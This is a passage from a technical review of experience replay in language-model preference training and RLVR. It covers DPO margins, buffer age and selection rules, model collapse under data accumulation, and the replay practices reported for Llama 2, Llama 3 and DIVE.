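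The disadvantage is that this loss keeps raising the probability of the stored answer even if it is no longer a good example. This is a minor concern when a checker grades the answers, because a correct solution remains correct. In preference training, however, a stored winner may be worse than what the policy now writes.

A *regulariser* penalises the policy for moving away from the stored probabilities. The cloning penalty of Rolnick and colleagues includes the KL divergence from the old policy to the current one, which grows without limit if the current policy abandons an action that the old policy used. *DyJR* applies a bounded penalty to each token, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL:

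f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log( (u + 1) / 2 )

Here u is the token's current probability divided by its stored one. The penalty is 0 when the probability hasn't changed, 0.08 when it has halved, and approaches 0.69 as the probability falls to zero. The penalty's gradient pushes a declining token back up most strongly when u is about 0.3, and only about a sixth as strongly when u is 0.01. The penalty is therefore better at keeping an answer available than at recovering one the policy has nearly lost.

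With the same buffer, the regulariser scored 34.1% and importance-weighted replay scored 32.6%. When the buffer admitted only answers to prompts where all eight answers were correct, the scores fell to 30.4% and 30.1%. Changing which answers the buffer admitted therefore affected the scores more than switching between these two losses.

*DyJR* also reports a test of variety. Each model wrote 16 solutions to each of 50 mathematics problems, and another language model grouped the solutions by strategy. The base model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, the model trained with GRPO on 12%, and the model trained with replay on 58%. The count includes coherent but incorrect strategies, so some of the fall under GRPO may come from the model making fewer mistakes.

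### Replay inside DPO

When a stored preference pair enters the DPO loss again, its contribution to the gradient depends on its *margin* m, the quantity inside σ in the loss. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived weights this contribution by σ(−m). When the policy and reference are identical, the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5. At a margin of 3, the weight is about 0.05.

If the reference model is still the original one, a pair that the policy has learned barely affects the update. Its weight rises again only if the policy's margin on that pair falls, reaching 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.73 at a margin of −1. Under this condition, replay therefore concentrates on preferences that the policy is losing, without a separate rule to find them.

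Such drift can occur because all pairs share the model's weights. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) shows that once a pair's own effect on the update has faded, changes in its margin come mainly from pairs the policy hasn't yet learned. If training on those pairs moves the weights in a conflicting direction, the old pair's margin shrinks. Replaying the old pair does little to counter this until its preference has weakened somewhat.

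Because the weight depends only on the margin, DPO replay can also fail to correct likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely during training. Suppose β is 0.1, and the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 20 and the rejected answer's by 50. The margin is 3 and the weight is only about 0.05, even though the chosen answer has become about 500 million times less likely. DPO replay helps preserve the order of the two answers but, unlike likelihood training, doesn't directly maintain the chosen answer's probability, so a developer who wants to keep a solution mode available can't rely on the DPO loss alone.

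Replacing the reference with the current policy resets a stored pair's margin to zero and its weight to 0.5, no matter how well the policy has already learned the pair. The next updates therefore apply the old preference again almost as if it were new.

For a single isolated pair and a fixed reference, Xu and colleagues show that the margin m satisfies m + exp(m) = 1 + ct, where t is training time and c is a constant. The margin therefore keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The table compares this with replacing the reference each time the margin reaches 1. One unit of time in the table is the time the margin takes to first reach 1.

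| Total margin from the original reference | Weight with the original reference | Time with the original reference | Time with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 8.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 21 | 4 |

With β at 0.1, one unit of margin corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in the odds, so replaying a pair over several rounds with a moving reference can separate the two answers far more than the original judgement warranted. This adds to the narrowing if the chosen answer was already the common one, but it may help restore a chosen answer that has since become rare. The effect therefore depends on which pairs the buffer contains.

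Xu and colleagues predict that if 5% of the labels are wrong, the typical margin settles at about 2.9 instead of growing indefinitely. But this limit is measured from the current reference model, so each replacement of the reference allows another increase of the same size.

For a stored pair meant to prevent forgetting, a weak push is an advantage while the policy still holds the preference. Some researchers regard the fading push as a defect, which makes sense for pairs the policy can still learn from. Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference partly because σ(−m) approaches zero during training. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which concerns models that take images as well as text, also recommends a moving reference, to keep the margin moderate at each stage of training.

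A developer can use the latest reference model for new pairs while keeping, for each stored pair, the reference log-probabilities from the round that produced it. The stored pair's margin then still includes what the policy has learned since that round, so replay makes a large update only if the policy has lost what it learned.

### A toy model of three kinds of store

The following toy model is an illustration constructed for this comparison, with no experiment behind it. A policy has a majority answer and a minority answer, and the minority answer starts with 30% of the probability. In each round, training on fresh samples multiplies the minority answer's odds by 0.9. Replay then supplies 20% of the next distribution:

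next share = 0.8 × (share after the fresh update) + 0.2 × (share in the buffer)

In the first round, for example, the fresh update lowers the minority share from 30% to 27.8%. If the minority share in the buffer is 30%, the next share is 0.8 × 27.8% + 0.2 × 30%, or 28.3%.

The table compares three kinds of replay buffer against training without replay. The rolling buffer holds answers from up to five previous policies. The full history holds answers from all previous policies in equal amounts, as reservoir sampling would on average. The permanent store always contains 30% minority answers.

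| Round | No replay | Rolling buffer | Full history | Permanent store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| 10 | 13% | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | 13% | 17% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 3% | 13% | 23% |

The rolling buffer slows the decline, but the minority share still approaches zero. Each new policy is slightly narrower than the last, and within a few rounds the buffer contains only answers from these narrower policies. In the long run, the minority share falls by about 5% of its value per round, instead of 10% without replay. If the buffer keeps the full history, the share also approaches zero, but much more slowly, because answers from the early rounds stay in the buffer. The share then falls by about a sixth each time the number of rounds doubles.

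Only the permanent store stops the decline. The minority answer's share settles at about 23%, where replay adds as much in each round as the fresh update removes. However strong the fresh update is, the share can't fall below 0.2 × 30% = 6%. With half as much replay, the share would settle at about 17%.

The most important assumption is linear mixing, which means that a 20% share of replay determines exactly 20% of the next distribution. A model trained by likelihood on a mixture of new and stored answers comes close to this if it has enough capacity and training to reproduce the mixture. Importance-weighted replay doesn't, because it keeps a rare answer's contribution small, and neither does DPO, which changes the odds between two answers without setting a target share for either. The percentages therefore don't predict the results of preference training, but the rolling buffer fails for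 a more general reason. A buffer that contains only what recent policies wrote, in the proportions in which they wrote it, narrows along with them.

Ferbach and colleagues use the same linear mixing in their theory of retraining on curated outputs, with a fixed reference distribution as the permanent store. They prove that the KL divergence from the reference distribution stays bounded if the reference share exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of outputs from which the user picks each winner. That is more than half the data when K is 2 and more than three quarters when K is 4. A smaller share may also be enough.

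They also retrained an image generator on the outputs a classifier was most confident about. Without real images, the proportions of the ten image classes grew more and more unequal. When two thirds of the training images were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### Accumulating data instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding old data with keeping it when models train on synthetic text. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories, starting each new model from scratch. Under replacement, each new model learned only from stories that the previous model had written. Under accumulation, it learned from the original stories and those of all the previous models.

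The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the team ran a control in which they replaced the old stories with enough new ones to match the accumulated total. The GPT-2 model's loss still rose, to 2.18. The benefit therefore came from keeping the older data, not only from having more data.

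The team explains the result with linear regression. Each model in a sequence learns from data that the previous model labelled with some random noise. Under replacement, the error after n rounds is n times the first model's error. Under accumulation, it is the first model's error times

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. After ten rounds, the factors are 10 and 1.55. The noise from round i affects only a fraction 1/i of the data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks with i². Replacing the data but increasing its quantity in each round gives a sum of 1/i, which is 2.9 after ten rounds and keeps growing slowly. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the comparison by proving that it holds with probability one, and not just on average.

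This result is more optimistic than the toy model's, where the minority answer disappears even when the full history is kept. The results differ because the noise in the regression has no preferred direction, so errors from different rounds partly cancel. Preference training selects answers, and its fresh updates may push the policy the same way in every round. Keeping all the old data dilutes that push but doesn't cancel it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't test selection, and they leave human filtering of the generated data, as in preference training, to future work.

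Their image experiment also shows that outputs can lose variety even when the loss stays bounded. They trained a sequence of generators on photographs of faces. Under replacement, the outputs eventually became a single kind of face. Under accumulation, the faces still differed in major features such as gender, but the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. In a review of earlier work on curated retraining, Falahati and colleagues similarly say that mixing in real data only partly restores diversity.

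## How old replayed examples should be

An old example usually comes from a policy that had narrowed less, so replaying it can protect behaviour that the current policy is losing. But the example also differs more from what the policy now writes, which can make the update noisier or pull the policy back towards worse answers. Most experiments on this trade-off use reinforcement learning with automatic scores and measure only accuracy, so they show the harm from old examples more clearly than the benefit.

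### Windows and recency weights

A rolling buffer draws equally from the last M rounds. Exponential recency weighting has no cut-off and gives an example from a rounds ago the weight w^a, where w is between 0 and 1. The half-life, the age at which the weight has halved, is log(0.5) / log(w) rounds.

With w at 0.9, an example's weight halves every 6.6 rounds. If every round adds the same number of examples, their weighted average age is nine rounds, and those at least 20 rounds old receive 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the total weight. A window of the latest 19 rounds, weighted equally, would have the same average age but include no examples that old.

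Despite its long tail, recency weighting eventually almost stops replaying old examples. After 50 rounds, examples from the first round receive only 0.05% of the draws. In the toy model of the previous section, the minority answer would eventually lose about 2.4% of its share per round with these weights and about 2.5% with the 19-round window, compared with 5% with the five-round buffer. The average age of the examples therefore matters far more in this model than the shape of the weights.

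Both rules ignore how useful an example is. Schaul and colleagues (2015) addressed usefulness in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, which replays surprising experiences more often. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, restate the sampling rule as

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α

where p_i is the priority of example i, usually the gap between the outcome and the agent's prediction of it. The exponent α controls how much priorities matter. With α at 0.6, an example with ten times the priority of another comes up about four times as often. The method then gives frequently drawn examples less weight in the loss, to reduce the bias from uneven sampling. The rule has no term for age.

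Wang and Ross (2019) added an emphasis on recent experience in *Boosting Soft Actor-Critic*, a study of simulated robots. Their agent makes K updates after each period of data collection. For update k, it draws uniformly from the newest c_k experiences, where

c_k = max( N · η^(1000k/K), c_min )

Here N is the buffer size, η is a number slightly below 1, and c_min is the smallest range allowed. With η at 0.996, the range shrinks from almost the whole buffer to its newest 2%. If c_min has no effect, about 65% of all draws come from the newest tenth of the buffer and about 5% from the older half. Each series of updates also ends on recent data, so updates on old data are less likely to overwrite what the agent has just learned.

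### Adding age to the priority

Ma and colleagues give a statistical reason to discount old examples. Importance weighting relies on ρ, the ratio of an old answer's current probability to its stored one. As the policy changes, a few answers get very large weights and most get weights near zero. The *effective sample size* is the number of fresh answers that would give an equally precise estimate:

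effective sample size = n / (1 + Var[ρ]) ≤ n · exp(−KL)

where n is the number of stored answers and KL is the divergence of the current policy from the old one. At a divergence of 1, a thousand stored answers are worth at most 368 fresh ones, and at 5 they are worth at most 7. These divergences apply to whole answers, so small changes add up. An average of 0.005 per token gives 5 over a thousand tokens.

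The team then assumes that the divergence grows in proportion to age, which makes the limit fall exponentially. This assumption is convenient but not always accurate. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between policies, so if a policy moved steadily in one direction, its divergence would grow faster than in proportion to age. The argument also concerns importance-weighted estimates, and DPO has no such weights, so the formula can't be used to calculate how quickly an old preference pair loses its value.

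Ma and colleagues multiply each example's priority by an age factor:

priority = ( |reward| + ε ) · exp( −age / τ )

where ε is a small constant and τ sets the speed of decay. They trained Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, following each update on fresh data with two on replayed data. The table shows the best score that each method reached during training.

| Task | No replay | Prioritised, no age factor | Prioritised, with age factor |
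|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME competition mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Box-pushing puzzle, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Box-pushing puzzle, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| Frozen-lake navigation, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| Frozen-lake navigation, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

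Replay always beat training without replay when it included the age factor, and never did otherwise. The best τ depended on the task. On the simple box puzzle, the peak score was 2.30 with τ at 500, 1.50 at 1,000 and −0.90 at 1,500. On the text version of the frozen lake, the score was highest with τ at 1,000 (0.336) and lowest at 500 (0.266).

Age may not explain all of this improvement. With τ at 500, an example's priority halves every 347 steps. The exponent α of 0.6 also applies to the age factor, so the chance of drawing the example halves only every 578 steps. The box-puzzle runs lasted at most 400 steps, and at the end of a 400-step run the trainer would still draw an example from the first step 62% as often as a new one with the same reward. The team describes age sometimes in training steps and sometimes in gradient updates. Counting three updates per step would lower the figure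 to 24%, which is still a gentle decay for such a large improvement.

The comparison also changed more than the age factor, because the version without it corrected the loss for uneven sampling and the default version did not. The paper lists a single random seed, and peak scores favour runs that fluctuate. The results are better evidence that reward-based replay can go badly wrong than that any particular half-life is right. They also don't show how replay affects the variety of outputs. On tasks where failure earns zero, the priority rule replays almost only successes, which could narrow the policy further.

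### An eight-step window and its alternatives

The *DyJR* experiments varied the age limit in RLVR, using the admission rule and Jensen–Shannon penalty described earlier. Each step combined 512 stored answers with 4,096 fresh ones. The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on six mathematics benchmarks after 240 steps.

| Window | Average accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
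| No replay (GRPO) | 29.8% | 3 |
| 8 steps | 34.1% | 3 |
| 16 steps | 32.9% | 1 |
| 32 steps | 31.7% | 1 |
| 64 steps | 30.9% | 1 |

The three eight-step runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the decline is probably not just noise, even though each longer window had only one run. However, accuracy on two of the six benchmarks was higher with 16 steps than with eight. The team also chose the eight-step window in pilot runs without a separate validation set, which may have favoured that setting.

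After the first 20 steps, each answer is drawn about 2.5 times on average whatever the window length, because the buffer admits about 205 answers per step and the trainer draws 512. But a longer window shifted the mix towards early answers more than its length suggests, because the buffer admits four times as many answers per step during the first 20 steps. At step 60, about two thirds of a full 64-step buffer would still come from those early steps, whereas an eight-step buffer would have dropped them all by step 29. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from replaying very early answers too heavily.

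A longer window helped when the buffer had a stricter admission rule, accepting answers only from prompts that the policy had answered correctly all eight times. Extending the window from eight to 32 steps raised accuracy from 30.4% to 31.3%, though each figure comes from a single run. Such prompts were scarce because the training set was hard, and the system skipped replay whenever the buffer held fewer than 512 answers. Including old examples can be better than having too few, even if a good supply of recent ones would be better still.

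The other controls show that recency is not enough by itself. All of the following rows are single runs.

| Change to the training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forward KL penalty in place of the Jensen–Shannon penalty | 32.5% |
| Jensen–Shannon penalty with a fixed reference | 31.7% |
| KL penalty with a fixed reference | 30.8% |
| Reverse KL penalty with recent answers | 29.4% |
| Penalty five times weaker | 32.7% |
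| Penalty four times stronger | 30.9% |
| Standard entropy bonus, no replay | 29.7% |
| Entropy bonus that adapts during training, no replay | 30.3% |

The reverse KL penalty scored slightly below GRPO without replay, even though it used recent answers. A fixed reference, which grows older throughout training, did better than the reverse KL penalty but worse than the default method. Rewarding randomness alone had almost no effect, so the benefit seems to require keeping particular successful answers available.

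*DyJR* also compares its method with RLEP, which stores up to 64 correct answers per prompt and trains on them directly. With two new answers per visit and about nine visits to each prompt, RLEP would not have reached that limit, so its buffer covered the whole run. RLEP's accuracy averaged 31.8% over three runs. The two methods differ in several other ways, but the comparison again gives no evidence that keeping examples longer improves accuracy.

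The team did not measure variety for the longer windows, which may have traded accuracy for preserving more solution modes. For the eight-step window, a test on database queries adds to the earlier evidence from mathematics. The team first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model five ways to approach a query, each with a recognisable opening phrase, and then counted how many appeared in 32 answers to each question. Before reinforcement learning, about 80% of questions produced all five. After GRPO, 95% produced only one. With replay, 89% produced at least two, but only 27% produced four.

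The short window slowed the loss considerably but didn't stop it, as expected, because the buffer narrows along with the policy. Responses with different opening phrases may still use the same reasoning, and the count includes wrong answers, so this is evidence more about learned formats than about correct solutions.

### Using policy change in place of age

Age is only an indirect measure of how well an example fits the current policy. Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, measure the fit directly, in RLVR with GRPO. Their buffer stores whole groups of answers to a prompt, along with the probability that the old policy gave each token. A group's *drift* is the average of

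( log π_now(token) − log π_old(token) )²

over all its tokens. The trainer rejects groups whose drift exceeds a threshold. In mathematics the threshold was 0.001, which corresponds to a typical change of about 3% in a token's probability. In a task that required a search engine it was 0.01, or about 10%.

The trainer considers groups in order of *headroom*, which is how much the policy can still learn from them. A token's headroom is 1 minus its probability if the answer has positive advantage, and its probability if the answer has negative advantage. Replay therefore favours groups with unlikely good answers or likely bad ones. In each step, the trainer puts replayed groups before fresh ones, similar to the order Wang and Ross used.

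The mathematics experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, which answered each test problem 32 times. "Best of 32" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 32. Both this measure and ordinary accuracy are averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Training | Groups per step | Average accuracy | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh groups only | 256 | 33.6% | 54.9% |
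| More fresh groups | 384 | 33.4% | 55.6% |
| Fresh groups and the most recent stored groups | 256 + 128 | 35.5% | 45.3% |
| Fresh groups and groups selected by headroom and drift | 256 + up to 128 | 35.3% | 55.7% |

Park and Chang report lower averages of 31.2% and 41.7% for replay of the most recent groups, but their own scores on the five benchmarks average 35.5% and 45.3%. On the corrected figures, their selection method has no advantage in ordinary accuracy, but it raises the share of problems solved within 32 attempts by ten percentage points.

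Replaying only the previous step's groups may have made the policy's answers more alike, since accuracy rose while the benefit of repeated attempts fell. But on questions that required a search engine, replaying recent groups raised the best-of-32 score from 41.7% to 46.2%, and the selection method reached 48.8%. None of these scores measures how many different kinds of solution the policy found.

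In mathematics, the selected groups were one to seven steps old, with an average of 2.7, and 44% were at least three steps old. Older groups failed the drift test more often, but some groups from the previous step failed it too. Late in training, the policy began to change abruptly and few older groups still passed, so the average age fell to 1.3 steps, an adjustment that a fixed window would not have made.

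Park and Chang also argue that replay delays entropy collapse. They measured how many logged steps each run took to enter a low-entropy phase after first reaching a given training score. The run with their replay method took 237 steps. The run with 384 fresh groups, which processed a similar number of groups per step, took 207, and the run with 256 fresh groups, which left replay out, took 318. Collapse therefore came later with replay than with 384 fresh groups, but sooner than with 256. They ran each method only once.

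Both parts of the selection rule seem to contribute, headroom more than the drift test. On MATH500, accuracy was 67.9% with the drift test alone, 71.4% with headroom alone and 72.2% with both. On the search task, a threshold of 0.001 rejected nearly all candidates, while 0.1 accepted 94% and let the mismatch between replayed data and policy grow about fourfold. Final training scores were still similar across the three thresholds tested, from 0.424 to 0.434, so the exact value was not critical there.

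A strict drift test can also exclude the examples that would do most to restore variety. Suppose a group has 16 answers of 500 tokens each, and one of them uses a method that the policy now rarely uses. If the token that begins this method has become 100 times less likely and nothing else has changed, the group's drift is (log 100)² / 8,000, or about 0.0027. The mathematics threshold of 0.001 would reject the group, but the search threshold of 0.01 would accept it. A drift test helps keep updates reliable, but a developer who wants to recover lost modes needs a looser threshold or a separate store.

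Baroian and Berger found that their replay results on Qwen2.5-Math did not carry over to other model families, and they warn against testing only on that model. Even in their buffer of prompts, the recorded success rates can go out of date, so they update a prompt's rate each time the policy answers it again.

### Mixing recent answers with high-reward ones

A training system can also use separate rules to draw fresh and old examples from its buffer. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) did this with several machines generating answers while another trained the policy. For each prompt in a batch, the trainer uses the most recently added answers with probability m. Otherwise it draws from the whole buffer, either favouring high rewards or covering high and low rewards equally. They warn that replaying only high-reward answers could cause collapse.

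Their loss does not require answers from the current policy. For an answer y to prompt x, it is

( log Z(x) + log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(y) / β )²

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the ideal probabilities add up to one, which the trainer estimates from a batch of answers. The loss is zero for every answer when the policy equals the ideal policy of KL-penalised training. Unlike importance weighting, this loss pushes a stored answer's probability back up if it has fallen below its ideal value, and the push grows with the gap between the logarithms.

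The summarisation experiments are the closest in this group to preference training, because the reward model learned from human comparisons. The generators received new weights every ten updates, so the recent answers were at most 19 updates old, while the others could date from any point in the run. With a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the win rate was 0.67 with m at 0.4, 0.82 at 0.5 and 0.80 at 0.6. About half recent data was enough, and slightly less gave a much lower win rate. But three settings don't establish a precise threshold, especially as the team reports that the results fluctuated.

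Arithmetic word problems needed fresher data. For these, Bartoldson and colleagues used recent answers 95% of the time and replaced the generators' weights every two updates. Performance fell when they did either less often. They conclude that how much older data harms performance depends on the task.

An experiment on automated attacks offers a rare direct comparison of how old data affects success and variety. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned to write prompts that draw harmful replies from a larger model. With 60% recent data and a buffer of 130,000 samples, 98.1% of its prompts succeeded, and the average distance in meaning between prompts was 0.35. With 50% recent data and a buffer of 150,000, success fell to 94.8% and the distance rose to 0.37. Older data went with more variety and less success, as the trade-off predicts. But the differences are small, and the experiment changed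 the buffer size and the share of recent data together.

### How much staleness the losses tolerate

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied how stale data affects preference training when generation and training run at the same time. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' summary, staler data could lower the win rate or move the policy further from its reference, and online DPO was the most robust of the methods tested. One likely reason is that DPO compares two answers without importance weights, so it avoids the unstable ratios that old data produces. Old pairs can still harm DPO training, because rejected answers that have become unlikely strengthen the squeezing effect.

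In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO worked well with answers up to 99 updates old, which supports the same conclusion. The instability they found in the chat experiments at the same setting may come partly from repeated passes over the small dataset.

Policy-gradient methods can tolerate long delays too, if they control extreme importance weights. In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) limit the second moment of these weights, a measure of their spread, by leaving out only the tokens with the most extreme weights. Their method matched training on fresh data even when the answers were at least 256 updates old. This shows that old answers can still be useful for improving accuracy, and that some of the damage they do in other systems comes from how the loss handles them.

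Comparing age limits across these studies is difficult because a "step" can contain one update or dozens.

| Training | Age of the examples | Approximate age in updates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO in mathematics (Lanchantin and colleagues) | up to 99 updates | up to 99 |
| *DyJR*, default window | 1 to 8 steps | 36 to 288 |
| *DyJR*, longest window | 1 to 64 steps | 36 to 2,304 |
| Park and Chang, mathematics | 1 to 7 steps | 6 to 42 |
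| Bartoldson and colleagues, recent half in summarisation | up to 19 updates | up to 19 |

Updates also vary in size. In its mathematics runs, *DyJR* used a learning rate 20 times that of Ma and colleagues, so the same number of updates could change the policy by very different amounts.

Iterative preference training also requires converting updates to rounds, and a round is usually a full pass over the prompts. With the datasets of Lanchantin and colleagues, the 288 updates of an eight-step window would cover nine rounds in chat but less than a tenth of one round in mathematics. A weight of 0.9 per round could therefore discount old examples quickly in one project and very slowly in another. Measuring how far the policy's probabilities on stored pairs have moved is a better guide than counting rounds, and it takes only one pass of the current model over those pairs, with no new answers to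 generate.

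## Replay in repeated preference training

Two of the studies below compare repeated preference training with and without replay, and only one of them, DIVE, measured variety. DIVE compared outputs with known answers instead of using a judge, so even the best evidence comes from a setting somewhat different from ordinary preference training. The remaining evidence comes from developers' accounts of what worked for them and from systems that introduced replay along with several other changes.

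### Practice at Anthropic and Meta

Researchers at Anthropic described an early version of the loop in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained the best policy they could and asked crowdworkers to compare its answers. They then trained new reward models on the new and existing comparisons together, and used these to train a new policy instead of continuing to train the old one.

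Reinforcement learning tends to lower a policy's entropy. The team was concerned that this would limit the variety of the comparisons, so they deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds of the loop. This is related to replay, but it keeps old policies instead of old answers. The older snapshots write new answers, which people then compare, so no stored label can go out of date. However, the developer has to run several models.

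The team described this as a partial solution and did not test it separately, but they did test data from the online loop by comparing two 52-billion-parameter policies. The first learned from a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between answers from early models. For the second, they replaced two thirds of these with comparisons between answers from later models, and half of the replacements came from the online loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports collecting fresh comparisons, but the team did not try fresh comparisons alone or a single snapshot, so we can't tell from this experiment what the older data or the extra snapshots contributed.

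Meta's developers reported a case of forgetting and recovery in *Llama 2* (2023). In each round, they sampled several answers to each prompt from the latest model and fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward. Up to version 3 of the chat model, they chose only among answers from the preceding version. The models kept improving overall, but the developers found by reading the outputs that version 3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. They then also included the best answers from all earlier rounds. They write that this improved performance considerably and fixed the problems, but they give no figures.

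Each new version started from the base model, so version 3 inherited little from version 2 apart from its selected answers. If few of those rhymed, version 3 had few examples of rhyme to learn from. Suppose version 1 rhymes in 20% of its poems and version 2 in 5%, and the reward model always scores rhyming poems higher. With ten samples per prompt, the best answer from version 2 rhymes for 40% of prompts. Choosing among ten samples from each version raises this to 94%. But if rhyme doesn't affect the score, only about 12.5% of the answers selected from the combined samples will rhyme. Pooling the best answers therefore restores a skill most reliably when the reward model gives higher scores to answers that show it.

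*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training with a different approach to old data. In each round, the developers fitted a reward model, fine-tuned the pretrained model on selected answers and other data, and then applied DPO with β = 0.1. They fitted the reward model to all the preference data then available, leaving out pairs of similar quality. For DPO, they used mainly the latest batches, which came from the best models of the previous rounds and so matched the current policy more closely. They also took the two answers to each prompt from different models, partly to vary the data. They report no comparison between recent batches and the full history.

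### Why Llama 2 brought old data back and Llama 3 dropped it

The difference in loss functions explains much of this apparent disagreement. Llama 2 trained on old answers with a likelihood loss. A good poem from version 1 is still good, and this loss raises its probability even if the current policy rarely writes anything like it. Llama 2 also selected the highest-reward answers from old and new ones together, which removed old answers that later models had surpassed.

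An old DPO pair may rank two answers that the current policy would almost never write. Suppose annotators in the first round preferred a mediocre answer to a bad one, and by the fifth round the policy usually writes good answers. Training on the old pair still separates the mediocre answer from the bad one, but it doesn't help the policy choose between good answers. Lowering the probability of a bad answer that is already unlikely can also cause the squeezing effect. The Llama 3 developers' choice also fits the *DyJR* results, where shorter windows gave higher accuracy.

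A reward model can still learn from such a pair, because it has to score answers of any quality and the mediocre answer is better than the bad one. The Llama 3 developers could therefore train the reward model on all the preference data they had collected and use it to select new answers for fine-tuning.

Llama 3's DPO stage also carried less risk of forgetting. Every round restarted from the pretrained model, the fine-tuning data included separate collections for code, mathematics and other languages, and the latest preference batches covered several capabilities. The developers added a likelihood term for the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop those answers from losing probability. A team that trains one model continuously on pairs from a narrow set of prompts has none of these protections, so Llama 3 is weak evidence that such a team can safely discard old pairs.

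### DIVE: choosing from the answers of every round

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) ran the most direct test of whether earlier answers can keep a policy varied in *DIVE*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the training solutions of GSM8K or of MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and then ran up to six rounds of preference training on the same questions. In each round, the latest model wrote 10 or 50 solutions to every question. They sorted these into correct and incorrect by final answer and formed up to five pairs per question. The loss weighted DPO (β = 0.4) and likelihood training on the correct solution equally, and each round used the previous round's model as the reference.

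The plain version formed its pairs from the latest model's solutions. Pooling added the solutions from all earlier rounds to the candidates. For diversity selection, the team first removed solutions whose embeddings were extreme outliers, then repeatedly added the solution that most increased the training set's variety. They added the outlier filter because selecting for variety alone had reduced accuracy, possibly by favouring low-quality solutions.

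In the table, the first number in each cell is the average embedding distance among correct solutions, and the percentage is the accuracy of a single attempt.

| Version | GSM8K, 10 samples | GSM8K, 50 samples | MATH, 10 samples | MATH, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.111 (70.4%) | 0.106 (71.8%) | 0.247 (17.6%) | 0.228 (18.6%) |
| Pooling | 0.119 (70.7%) | 0.118 (71.6%) | 0.242 (19.4%) | 0.247 (19.0%) |
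| Selection | 0.125 (70.3%) | 0.145 (71.6%) | 0.245 (17.8%) | 0.264 (18.8%) |
| Pooling and selection | 0.132 (70.7%) | 0.152 (72.2%) | 0.254 (18.8%) | 0.273 (19.4%) |

Pooling alone increased the distance in three settings and reduced it slightly in the fourth. With ten samples per round, 50 of the 60 candidates in the sixth round come from earlier models. But if the trainer draws from this pool without selecting for variety, common methods still dominate, because the earlier models also used them most often.

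Selection had a larger effect than pooling when the model wrote 50 solutions per question. Adding the pool to selection increased the distance further in all four settings, but only by 0.007 to 0.009. Using both raised the distance above the plain version by between 3% (MATH with 10 samples) and 43% (GSM8K with 50). Counts of distinct word sequences followed a similar pattern. On GSM8K with 50 samples, the score among correct solutions was 0.309 for the plain version, 0.348 with pooling, 0.440 with selection and 0.448 with both.

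Most of the differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. More variety did not always mean more problems solved. With 50 samples per problem on MATH, the combined version had the most varied correct solutions but solved 58.6% of problems at least once, compared with 60.6% for the plain version.

The table gives each version's best round, so rows may come from different rounds. This could favour a version that peaked early, before it had lost much variety. But the results over all six rounds support the same conclusion. In the plain version, variety fell steadily, and it fell further with 50 samples than with 10. With pooling and selection, variety held steady or rose, and the gap widened with further rounds.

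Some of the gain from selection is unsurprising, because the selection step used the same kinds of measure as the evaluation. Qin and colleagues therefore tried other measures, including two larger embedding models and the number of distinct chains of equations in GSM8K solutions. The combined version was more varied on all of them. The equation count is the most convincing, since rewording a solution does not change its equations.

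They also grouped questions by how often the model answered them correctly. In the easiest group, where at least 80% of answers were correct, variety among correct solutions fell by 43.8% over the rounds. It fell by 19.7% in the hardest group, where fewer than 20% were correct. This fits the softmax calculation, in which the odds between two equally good answers become more uneven as errors disappear. It also suggests that using the same replay share for every prompt may be inefficient, because easy prompts lose more variety.

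#### Keeping old answers compared with sampling more

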